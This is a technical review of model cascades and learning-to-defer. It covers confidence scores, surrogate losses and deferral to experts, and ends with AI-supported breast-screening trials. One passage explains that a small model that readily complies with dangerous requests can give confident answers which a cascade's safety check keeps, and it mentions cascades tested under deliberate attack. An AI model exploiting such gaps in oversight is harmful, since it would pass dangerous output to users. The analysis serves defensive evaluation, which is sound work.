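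For the same reason, adding a third, fourth or fifth model rarely helped. In 118 of 135 comparisons, allowing more than two models brought no improvement on new questions, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. With simulated scores that had an AUROC of 0.9 and depended only on the current model's mistakes, a third model helped on four of the five question sets. Real scores for the first model had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.80.

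Another approach is to predict the second model's confidence directly. In *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, Warren and Dras (2025) trained a small model to do this from the question alone, using 86 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of the cascade's first model. A separate classifier combined the small model's estimate with signals from the first model's internal layers to predict whether only the second model would be right.

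Warren and Dras tested the method on multiple-choice questions with two Llama 2 models. By escalating 9% to 18% of questions, their cascade matched the accuracy of escalating 20% based on ordinary confidence. Across all their comparisons, total computation fell by 5.8% to 42.5%. The tiny model's estimates were poorly calibrated but still useful as a rough guide. On yes-or-no questions, however, the first model's internal signals worked slightly better alone, and even the second model's actual confidence would not have improved on them.

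### Reading confidence from generated text

An image classifier gives one probability for each class, but a language model assigns a probability to each *token* (a word or part of a word) in its answer, so a cascade has to reduce many numbers to one. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Model Cascades* that the obvious choice, the probability of the whole answer, favours short answers because it is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of 5 tokens has a probability of 77% and one of 50 tokens only 8%. A threshold on this product tends to escalate long answers whether or not they are good.

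Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens removes this effect, but Gupta and colleagues found that it tends to overcorrect, so that the cascade escalates short answers instead. An average can also hide a single improbable token that matters, such as a name or a dose. If 19 tokens in a 20-token answer have a probability of 0.99 and the other has a probability of 0.2, the average on this logarithmic scale is the same as if every token had a probability of 0.91.

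Gupta and colleagues therefore looked at *quantiles* of the token probabilities. The lowest quantile is the probability of the least likely token, which is 0.2 in the example. They also trained a small network to combine several quantiles with the two simpler scores. The network learned to predict whether only the larger model would be right on tasks with right and wrong answers, and the difference in quality between the two models' outputs on translation. The table gives results for two sizes of Google's FLAN-T5 model. Each figure is the change in answer quality compared with escalating at random, averaged over escalation rates.

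| Task | Whole answer | Average token | Lowest token | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
| Questions in Swahili (TyDiQA) | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |
| French-to-English translation | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |

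On two of these tasks, escalating answers with a low overall probability was worse than picking answers at random. No single quantile worked well on every task. The learned rule was the most consistent, although it did worse than the simplest score in Swahili. *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* also found that the usefulness of the average depends on the type of output. A developer therefore can't assume that a score tested on one kind of question will work on another.

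Sometimes no threshold separates right answers from wrong ones. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) measured the entropy of small models' token probabilities on five datasets. Average entropy was close to zero for both right and wrong answers, so a cascade that used this score would either keep nearly everything or escalate almost indiscriminately.

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. This needs no access to token probabilities, but the stated confidence is often unreliable, as it was for Claude Haiku 3. Gupta and colleagues cite a finding by Shrivastava and colleagues that stated confidence was less reliable than token probabilities, even when the probabilities came from a different, weaker model. In *I Know What I Don't Know*, Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) told a small model to lower its confidence when uncertain, or to answer "N"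 if it didn't know. Neither instruction reliably helped the cascade.

### Agreement between answers

If several attempts at a question produce different answers, at least one is wrong. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea by having several small models answer each question and passing it to a larger model unless enough of them agree. The method needs no training or confidence scores. When the small models ran on a user's device and the large one on a remote server, it cut communication costs by up to 14 times. With commercial models, it cost 2 to 25 times less per request than earlier language-model cascades.

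Kolawole and colleagues also define "safe" deferral rules, which let a cascade replace a large model without reducing average accuracy. Under such a rule, the cascade can still do worse than the large model on rare hazardous inputs if it does slightly better on common ones.

One way to use fewer models is to ask a single model the same question several times. *Semantic entropy* measures how much the answers differ in meaning, ignoring wording. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested a simplified version on school mathematics problems, with a large model about 12 times the size of the small one. This version predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871. Using it to choose which questions to escalate raised accuracy by up to nine points over choosing at random at the same escalation rate.

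That result concerns whether the small model is wrong, but escalation helps only when the small model is wrong and the large model is right. It therefore helps mostly on questions of medium difficulty, since the small model can answer the easy ones and neither model can answer the hardest. In the same mathematics test, the number of reasoning steps a problem required barely predicted whether escalation would help, with an AUROC of 0.522. On questions about obscure facts, Pishehvar and colleagues stopped testing the score because neither model had the knowledge to answer.

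They also found that one of their best results was misleading. Semantic entropy seemed to work well on artificial arithmetic problems, but a rule that only counted digits and operations did equally well without running any model. Before generating repeated answers to compute a score, a developer should check that the score adds information beyond what can be learned from the question alone.

Repeated answers can also cost more than they save. If the cascade draws *k* answers from the small model, escalates a share *r* of questions and pays *g* times as much for an answer from the large model, its cost per question is *k* + *r* × *g* times the price of one small-model answer, compared with *g* times that price for always using the large model. The cascade is therefore cheaper only when *g* > *k* ÷ (1 − *r*). With ten answers and a large model that costs 12 times as much, the cascade saves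 money only if it escalates fewer than one question in six.

A weakness of relying on agreement that matters more for safety is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Its semantic entropy is then zero, so the cascade keeps the answer. Using several different models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may make the same ones.

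### Lowering confidence in wrong answers

Rabanser and colleagues change the small model itself with a method called *Gatekeeper*. After ordinary training, they train the model further on examples with known answers, using a loss with two parts:

loss = *α* × (loss on right answers) + (1 − *α*) × (loss on wrong answers)

The first part of Gatekeeper's training loss rewards high confidence when the model is right. When the model is wrong, the second part pushes its probabilities towards equality, so that no answer has a high score. The weight *α* sets the balance between the two parts. Gatekeeper needs only the right answers for training, unlike methods that train the first model and the deferral rule together using information about the second model.

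Rabanser and colleagues measured how much of the gap between random and ideal escalation the cascade closed. On two sets of science questions, Gatekeeper increased this share 7-fold and 10-fold for a small language model. The original model's confidence had therefore closed at most a seventh of the gap on one set and a tenth on the other.

At low values of *α*, the small model separates right answers from wrong ones best, but the method also makes it less accurate. The model in effect unlearns harder questions and concentrates on easy ones. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) reports the same trade-off on CIFAR-100 with a fixed confidence threshold. The lowest *α* tested closed 99% of the gap, but the cascade classified only 68.7% of photos correctly, while the highest closed 67% of the gap and raised accuracy to 74.4%.

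Gatekeeper lowers confidence only on the kinds of mistake that occur in its training examples, which limits its use for hazardous inputs. If an attack or a disease looks different from all of those examples, the loss does not ensure that the model's confidence will be low.

### Confidence under distribution shift

Mitra and colleagues then tested how well Gatekeeper cascades perform on degraded images. They trained and tuned the cascade on clean photos and kept the same threshold for the degraded ones. On clean photos from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the cascade was 92.2% accurate, against 94.1% for the large model alone. With visual noise added, the cascade's accuracy fell to between 38% and 58%, depending on the severity. At the mildest level, the large model alone still classified 84% of photos correctly. Much of the loss therefore came from the deferral rule, which no longer sent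 the right photos to the large model.

A better deferral rule can fix a cascade only if the second model still works. On CIFAR-100, severe noise left both models with an accuracy of around 10% or less, so better deferral could not have helped.

A further test used sequences of 30 frames in which blur, snow, fog or other effects gradually increased. The small model escalated less as the pictures got worse, when it should have escalated more. On CIFAR-10, the escalation rate dropped from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, while accuracy fell to between 80% and 85%. On CIFAR-100, escalation dropped from 78.7% to about 60%. The small model had become more confident on pictures it was worse at classifying. The cascade's answers also changed less often from one frame to the next, so an operator who took stable answers as a sign that the cascade was working well would have been wrong.

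This is the failure behind the safety bottleneck, measured in a real cascade but with ordinary photos instead of hazardous inputs. The drop showed up in the overall escalation rate because every input in this test shifted. It would not have shown up there if only rare hazardous inputs had shifted.

### Safety errors when a cascade replaces the large model

Few studies measure how many more hazardous inputs a service mishandles when a cascade replaces its large model. The formula for the safety bottleneck shows what such a study would need to find. With *H* hazardous inputs, the large model alone mishandles *H* × *e*₂. Subtracting this from the cascade's total leaves

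extra harm = *H* × *k* × (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

where *k* is the share of hazardous inputs the first stage keeps, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two models' error rates on the inputs it keeps. (This assumes that escalated inputs get the same answers as before.) Suppose 100 of 100,000 questions are hazardous, the first stage keeps half of them, and it mishandles 40% of those, where the large model would have mishandled 2%. The cascade then adds 19 harmful failures, but they lower overall accuracy by only 0.019 percentage points.

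Ordinary evaluations are far too coarse to detect very rare errors. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a cascade of two Claude models graded student work at 76% lower cost than the larger model alone. Its grades were not measurably worse overall, but the test could not rule out a drop of up to 0.039 in the agreement score, where 1 is perfect. That uncertainty may be acceptable for grading, but the test provides little evidence about errors that occur once in several thousand cases.

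Results for particular types of error can also differ from the average. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades that detect false or unsupported statements in generated text. For three types of error, accuracy was highest when the first model escalated 20% to 30% of cases. For another, every escalation rate tested made accuracy worse, so the same rate can suit some types of error and not others. These cascades put their most accurate model first, so the results don't show what happens when a weak model screens for a strong one.

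Sun and colleagues measured harmful answers from cascades under deliberate attack. Their results don't show how often a cascade gives a harmful answer to a plainly worded dangerous request that its large model would have refused.

There is reason to expect a difference, because the usual confidence scores don't measure danger. Token probabilities reflect how predictable an answer is to the model that wrote it. If a small model readily complies with a dangerous request, its answer may be fluent and highly probable, in which case the cascade will keep it. Agreement among several small models doesn't measure danger either, since they will agree if they all comply. Even a perfect estimate of factual correctness would not help, because accurate instructions for making a weapon are more harmful than wrong ones. A developer can test for this by running the same hazardous requests through the cascade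 and through the large model alone, and counting the harmful answers that the first stage kept.

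## Learning to defer to an expert

Jitkrittum and colleagues added their learned deferral rules to a first model that was already trained. Learning to defer instead trains the first model and the rule together, using records of how the second stage handled the same inputs. The first model is a classifier, and the second stage is usually a person, called the *expert*. Joint training lets the classifier specialise in the inputs that the expert handles badly.

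### The system loss and its surrogate

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method its standard form. Each training example consists of an input *x*, the correct answer *y* and the expert's answer *m*. The classifier's answer is *h*(*x*), and the deferral rule *r*(*x*) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it keeps the input. The *system loss* counts the classifier's mistakes where it answers and the expert's mistakes where the system defers:

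system loss = average of [(1 − *r*(*x*)) × 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *r*(*x*) × 1{*m* ≠ *y*}]

Here 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

The best classifier picks the most likely class, which has true probability *p*₁. The expert is right with probability *p*₂. If deferring carries no penalty, the optimal rule is to defer when *p*₂ ≥ *p*₁. The expert may know things that the input leaves out, such as a patient's history, so *p*₂ can exceed *p*₁ even if the classifier is as good as the input allows.

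Developers can't train a neural network on the system loss directly. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. But the system loss only counts mistakes, so a tiny change in the parameters usually alters no decision and leaves the loss unchanged. Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that should lead to the same decisions when minimised.

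Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more class. The network gives every class and "defer" a score, and a *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If *w*(*y*) is the weight on the correct class and *g* the weight on "defer", then

surrogate loss = −log *w*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} × log *g*

The first term rewards weight on the correct class. The second rewards weight on "defer", but only when the expert was right. In use, the system picks the option with the largest weight.

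For a single input, the average of this loss is lowest when each class's weight is its true probability divided by 1 + *p*₂ and the weight of "defer" is *p*₂ ÷ (1 + *p*₂). Dividing everything by the same number doesn't change which option is largest. Suppose two classes have probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the expert is right 90% of the time. The ideal weights are then 0.37 and 0.16 for the classes and 0.47 for "defer", so the system correctly defers.

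A surrogate loss with this property is *consistent*, meaning that minimising it would produce the best possible classifier and deferral rule if the training data were unlimited and the network could represent any function.

Real networks and datasets fall short of those conditions. In one test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated two groups of inputs, an expert who did well on one group, and a classifier that could only separate classes with a straight line. A classifier trained alone must use one line for both groups and may fit neither well, whereas joint training could fit the line to the group that the expert handles badly. Joint training raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over 200 simulations. But the gain came from an altered loss that ignores the correct class whenever the expert is right. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick,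 2022) notes that this change removes the consistency guarantee. The consistent loss did no better than separate training.

The consistent loss did help on CIFAR-10 photos, where a simulated expert knew some of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. It was most useful when data were scarce. With 2,000 training photos and an expert who knew five classes, the system was 70.1% accurate, compared with 62.3% for a system that used separate networks to estimate the classifier's and the expert's confidence.

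### Estimates above 100%

A developer may also want to know *p*₂ itself, for example to charge for the expert's time or to warn users how often the expert is wrong. At the optimum, *g* = *p*₂ ÷ (1 + *p*₂), which rearranges to

*p*₂ = *g* ÷ (1 − *g*)

Since *p*₂ can't exceed 1, the ideal *g* never exceeds one half, but the softmax doesn't enforce that limit. If a trained network outputs *g* = 0.6, the formula gives the expert a 150% chance of being right.

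Verma and Nalisnick found that the estimate is often above 1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and guessed on the other five. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test photos. Capping those values at 1 doesn't solve the problem, because an estimate of 1 means that the expert can't be wrong. Even with the cap, the calibration error was 7.58%. Using *g* itself as the estimate gave errors above 30% for useful experts.

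This flaw need not change which inputs the system defers, since that depends only on which weight is largest. But it matters for any decision that uses the estimate. For example, an operator who believes the second stage almost never fails has little reason to add another check behind it.

Verma and Nalisnick fix this with a *one-versus-all* loss, which replaces the shared softmax with a separate yes-or-no estimate for each class and another for whether the expert will be right. Each estimate comes from its own logistic function, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The loss is still consistent, and it reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-10 to 3.01%. On photos of skin lesions, with a second model acting as the expert, the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of expert error fell from 26.7 to 8.0. Overall accuracy was similar or better.

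Verma and Nalisnick caution that the one-versus-all classifiers in this repair may do poorly when data are scarce or the classes are severely imbalanced, which is a drawback for rare hazards. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) showed that the flaw came from losses that treat "defer" and the classes symmetrically, not from the softmax itself. The paper introduced an asymmetric softmax loss that is consistent and gives valid probabilities.

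### Choosing among several experts

When several experts are available, the system also has to choose whom to ask. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended both losses to this case. In the softmax version, each expert *j* has a weight *g*ⱼ, and the estimated chance that this expert is right is

*g*ⱼ ÷ (1 − sum of all the experts' weights)

Because the experts' estimates share a denominator, an error in one expert's weight affects every estimate. If one expert is right 90% of the time on some input and another 50%, their ideal weights are 0.375 and 0.208, from which the formula recovers 90% and 50%. If the first weight is instead 0.45, with the excess taken from the classes' weights, the estimates become 132% and 61%. The second expert's accuracy is then overestimated even though its weight is correct.

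Verma and colleagues tested this with four simulated experts, one of whom always guessed. As they made the other three more accurate, the softmax version's calibration error for the guessing expert rose at almost the same rate, while the one-versus-all version's estimates for that expert stayed well calibrated. In another test, with between 4 and 20 identical experts, the average calibration error was about 4.5% with the softmax and 2% with one-versus-all. Better calibration didn't always lead to better decisions, since the softmax system was more accurate with 20 experts.

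A system can also ask more than one expert. Verma and colleagues used conformal prediction to choose a set of experts for each input, then took a majority vote. When only one or two of ten simulated experts were reliable, this method was around 90% accurate, while a vote among the five top-ranked experts was less than 80% accurate.

Adding experts can make a system worse even if its loss is consistent. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) trained systems on CIFAR-10 with growing pools of simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped. The table gives the accuracy of each system as a whole.

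| Training loss | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, no deferral | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Softmax | 81.5% | 79.0% | 71.2% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% |
| One-versus-all | 90.1% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| Separate class and expert estimates | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |

The softmax loss has one term for the correct class and one for every expert who is right. A photo that all 32 experts classify correctly therefore has 33 times as much total weight in training as one they all get wrong. This concentrates training on inputs that the experts already handle well, although the system most needs a good classifier for the inputs they handle badly.

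Another recent loss avoids the problem by rewarding only the highest-scoring expert among those who are right, but it lowers the scores of the other correct experts. In a simulation with a specialist in a rare kind of input, a system trained with this loss never chose the specialist on examples that another expert also got right. With Montreuil and colleagues' own loss, the last in the table, the system chose the specialist 99.4% of the time. That loss uses an ordinary softmax for the classes and a separate yes-or-no estimate for each expert. A service that has a specialist in a rare danger would want to run this kind of test before relying on a learned rule.

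The simulated pools probably exaggerate the differences between the losses. On CIFAR-10 photos with 5 to 20 answers each from real people, Montreuil and colleagues' loss reached 96.2%, while the other three losses in the table ranged from 95.3% to 96.0%.

### Guarantees for limited models

Consistency guarantees little for a network that can't represent every function, such as the straight-line classifier in Mozannar and Sontag's simulation. A surrogate loss with *realizable consistency* provides a guarantee in one such case. If some classifier and rule of the chosen type would make no system errors, minimising the surrogate finds such a pair. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues showed that neither the softmax nor the one-versus-all loss has this property. They proposed a loss that does, but couldn't determine whether it was also consistent in the ordinary sense. In *Realizable H-Consistent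 and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it is and described a wider family of losses with both properties.

The new loss differs from the original in a simple way. When the expert is right, the original softmax loss rewards weight on the correct class and, separately, weight on "defer". The two compete for the same total, so the loss stays above zero even if the system makes no mistakes. The new loss rewards their sum:

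loss = −2 × log(*w*(*y*) + 1{*m* = *y*} × *g*)

The network can then reduce the loss to zero by putting all its weight on either option, so a limited classifier doesn't have to fit inputs that the expert handles.

On real data, the stronger guarantee has made little difference to accuracy. Mao and colleagues compared six losses on three datasets, and the best and worst differed by less than a percentage point on each. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) extended realizable consistency to several experts. On artificial data for which an error-free system existed, only the new losses came close to 100% accuracy. On four ordinary image sets, the new loss was at most 1.3 percentage points more accurate than the older ones.

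Systems with similar accuracy can defer very different shares of their inputs. On photos of house numbers, the 2025 loss produced a system that kept 27% of the images, while the two older losses produced systems that kept 65% and 79%. All three systems were about 96% accurate. These guarantees therefore don't determine how many inputs stay with the first stage.

The guarantees also concern the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. For arbitrary costs, Mao and colleagues proved both properties for a version of the loss that is linear rather than logarithmic in the weights. When Montreuil and colleagues tested this linear loss with several experts, the trained system deferred every input on a forest-cover dataset, and its classifier was barely better than guessing on CIFAR-10. The linear loss is nearly flat when almost no weight is on an acceptable option, so it gives training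 little direction. It worked well in Mao and colleagues' tests, which had two experts with separate areas of competence, so these failures may depend on the pool of experts.

Mao and colleagues also proved a limit on the system's error when training stops early. If the network can represent any function and the logarithmic loss is within *t* of its minimum, the system's error is within √(2*t*) of the best possible error. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.001, the loss must be within 0.0000005 of its minimum. If one input in a thousand is hazardous, the system could still mishandle every hazardous input and stay within that gap, because hazardous inputs make up only 0.001 of the total.

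### Using the method against rare hazards

The standard system loss counts all mistakes equally, so the rule that minimizes it can be dangerous. Suppose a request has a 1% chance of being hazardous, and an expert would judge it correctly 95% of the time. Calling the request harmless is right 99% of the time, so the rule lets it through rather than deferring to the expert. This happens even with perfect estimates and no distribution shift.

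Mozannar and Sontag also give a loss for unequal costs. On each training example, every option *i* has a cost *c*(*i*), whether it is a class or "defer". If *c*(max) is the highest of these costs, then

loss = −Σ (*c*(max) − *c*(*i*)) × log *w*(*i*)

A system that minimises this loss chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that clearing a hazardous request costs 1,000 and blocking a harmless one costs 1. Clearing the request in the example then has an expected cost of 10, blocking it 0.99, and asking the expert 0.55. The system should now defer, unless the expert's time costs more than 0.44. A developer who uses learning to defer for safety should therefore start with this version.

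Penalizing some mistakes more than others can't make up for missing examples. Mozannar and Sontag tested a case with few expert records, using real people's answers to 5,000 photos. They trained one network on these answers to predict where people go wrong, applied it to 50,000 other photos, and trained the full system on all of them. The system reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for the method with separately estimated confidences. People were wrong on about 5% of photos, so the 5,000 records contained around 240 mistakes. If one input in a thousand were hazardous, 5,000 records would contain about five, and an expert with the same error rate would probably have judged all five correctly, leaving the system with no examples of the expert missing a hazard.

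Developers can deliberately collect hazardous inputs and pay experts to judge them. They must then adjust for the inflated share of hazards in the training data, and the estimates may not hold for kinds of hazard they didn't collect. Records from normal operation can't replace this data because the expert sees only the inputs that the current system defers, so the records contain nothing about the hazardous inputs that the system wrongly keeps.

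The correct answers must also come from a source other than the expert. If a developer treats the expert's verdict as the truth, then *m* always equals *y* and the expert appears infallible. The best rule is then to defer everything, or, if deferral carries a fixed penalty, to abstain according to Chow's rule. Later tests can show whether a scanned patient has cancer, but the only check on a suspicious request to a chatbot may be another person's opinion.

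A good classifier and a good expert can also combine badly for some groups. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged as offensive or hateful when they were in African-American English. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 for a system that compared their confidence to decide when to defer. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better. Testing the classifier and expert separately would not have revealed the larger gap, so developers need to measure errors for each group in the combined system.

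### When the expert or the inputs change

A person's reliability varies over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans. They correctly read 82.7% of cancer-free scans early in the morning, but only 71.7% late in the morning. A deferral rule trained on their average accuracy would defer to them too rarely at first and too often later.

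Mou and colleagues trained a system that tracks time and receives feedback on whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people over a session. For the person whose accuracy dropped sharply late in the session, the system was 93.7% accurate, compared with 90.4% for ordinary learning to defer. The gains for the other two were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. When the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were similar, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest could not be distinguished from chance.

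Most of the improvement came from learning how an expert's accuracy usually changes during a session. Removing feedback on the expert's answers lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but it still added only 0.58 points when one person's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points. The system is therefore better at anticipating ordinary tiredness than at detecting an unusual drop in an expert's accuracy.

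The system gets feedback only on inputs that it defers, so if it rarely defers to a tired expert, it can't detect that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. They also warn that keeping more inputs as the expert tires reduces human oversight, which is harmful if the classifier is wrong. A tired expert may still recognise a danger that the classifier has never seen. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers a more general problem, in which both the available experts and their reliability can change between rounds.

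Mou and colleagues assume that the inputs don't change. If they do, both estimates behind the deferral rule can be wrong. Suppose a new kind of attack looks harmless to the classifier, which estimates a 98% chance that it is right. The system estimates from past requests that the expert has a 93% chance of being right, so it leaves the request with the classifier, although the expert would have recognised the attack.

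Some research addresses changing or unfamiliar inputs. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) deals with data whose behaviour changes over time. Mao and colleagues leave unfamiliar inputs to future work in their 2025 paper, but point to a framework by Charusaie and Samadi that adds requirements to a trained system, such as detecting inputs unlike the training data. A developer can use such a detector to escalate unfamiliar inputs regardless of the two accuracy estimates, but an attack that resembles ordinary requests will get past it. Escalating a random sample of the inputs the weaker model keeps works without recognising the attack, but the sample has to be large to include rare hazards.

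## Breast screening: a risk score decides how many radiologists look

Breast screening is one of the few areas where researchers have tried a cascade on tens of thousands of people and later learned which hazardous inputs it had passed as harmless. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). A second reader finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, according to a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023). But radiologists are scarce, and more than 99% of the women have no cancer. Lång and colleagues report on MASAI, a Swedish trial that tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need a second reader.

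### How the trial worked

The trial enrolled women at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. After each scan, a computer randomly assigned the woman to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan without AI, and the second could see the first's assessment. The women and the staff who took the images did not know the group assignments, but the radiologists did.

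In the AI-supported group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI was therefore the first stage of a cascade, and escalation added a second radiologist. Scans that weren't escalated still had one human reader, which is more protection than most cascades give. Transpara's makers had calibrated the system so that about a tenth of scans would get each score, but only 7.2% of the trial's scans scored 10, so the fixed threshold escalated over a quarter fewer scans than expected. Two radiologists also read the 342 scans on which the software failed, so a failure of the first stage led to more checking.

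Radiologists also used the AI while reading the scans. They saw the risk score of every scan, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could display the AI's marks on suspicious areas after first looking without them. For the 1% of scans with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

### Cancers found and readings saved

Lång and colleagues checked safety after 80,000 women had enrolled. AI-supported screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard group. They could have stopped the trial if the AI-supported figure had been only 3. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers all the women in the trial, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the main result. Interval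 cancers are those diagnosed between screenings, and sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

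AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Lång and colleagues also reported how many cancers were found at each risk score among the first 40,000 women in the AI-supported group.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Scans | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
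| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The 7% of scans with a score of 10 contained 85% of the cancers found, while radiologists found only one cancer per about 5,000 scans with scores of 1 to 7. But these counts include only cancers that a radiologist noticed, so they can make the first stage look safer than it is. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores because they expected this to reduce false alarms on low-risk scans and missed cancers on high-risk ones. However, seeing a score of 2 could also lead a lone reader to dismiss a faint tumour.

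### Interval cancers as a check on kept scans

An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the woman's next screening, or within two years of her last scheduled one. Typically she notices a lump and sees a doctor, and the diagnosis enters a cancer registry, where researchers can link it to her earlier scan. They can therefore find hazardous inputs that the system passed as harmless without rereading a huge random sample of cleared scans. Most cascades have no such check; for example, someone who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot does not report it to the company.

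The check takes years, though. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval-cancer result came out in January 2026. If a hospital had updated its AI in the meantime, the result would have applied to a system it no longer used.

The rates in the trial correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result narrowly met this criterion. The news site ecancer reported a 12% reduction, which the trial did not establish.

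AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard reading but had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity therefore rose mainly because screening found more cancers, and much less because fewer emerged later. Randomisation should have made the groups alike, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive cancers most likely to be harmless.

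Interval cancers are also an imprecise count of mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw no sign of cancer in 82 of the cases, even in retrospect, and the other 37 (31%) were potentially missed. If the same share applied in Sweden, the 18% increase in interval cancers that MASAI could not rule out might mean that readers missed almost 60% more visible cancers. The count also leaves out slow-growing cancers that a reader misses and the next screening finds.

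Good overall results can hide poor results for one group here too. Invasive lobular cancer, which is sometimes hard to see on a mammogram, was the only main type that AI-supported screening found less often, with 31 cases against 40. The difference may be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a study in which the AI did not tend to give these cancers low scores.

The trial also can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of the AI's marks. Removing the second reader from most scans may have caused radiologists to miss some cancers, while the marks helped them find a larger number, and the totals show only the net effect. Separating the two would require a third group in which radiologists saw the scores and marks but two of them still read every scan. The trial used one AI system and one make of scanner in a single country, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five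 years' experience. Because a person read every scan, the trial also didn't measure how many cancers the AI would miss if it cleared scans by itself.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) estimated this in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* by running another commercial system, Vara, on scans taken at ten Norwegian centres between 2004 and 2021. If the AI had cleared the 70% of scans with the lowest risk scores and no radiologist had read them, it would have cleared 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists found (1.8%) and 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%). Together, these are 9.4% of all the cancers, so a developer who checked the AI only against cancers that radiologists had found would put its miss rate at about a fifth of the true figure.

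Existing screening had also missed the 625 interval cancers, so leaving them to the AI would not have added to the harm. Hovda and colleagues estimate that sensitivity would have fallen only slightly, from 76.7% to 75.3%. But some of the other 107 cancers were not subtle, and in 12 of them both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion. Because of the cancers in the cleared scans, sensitivity could not exceed 90.6% even if the radiologists made no mistakes on the remaining 30% of scans.

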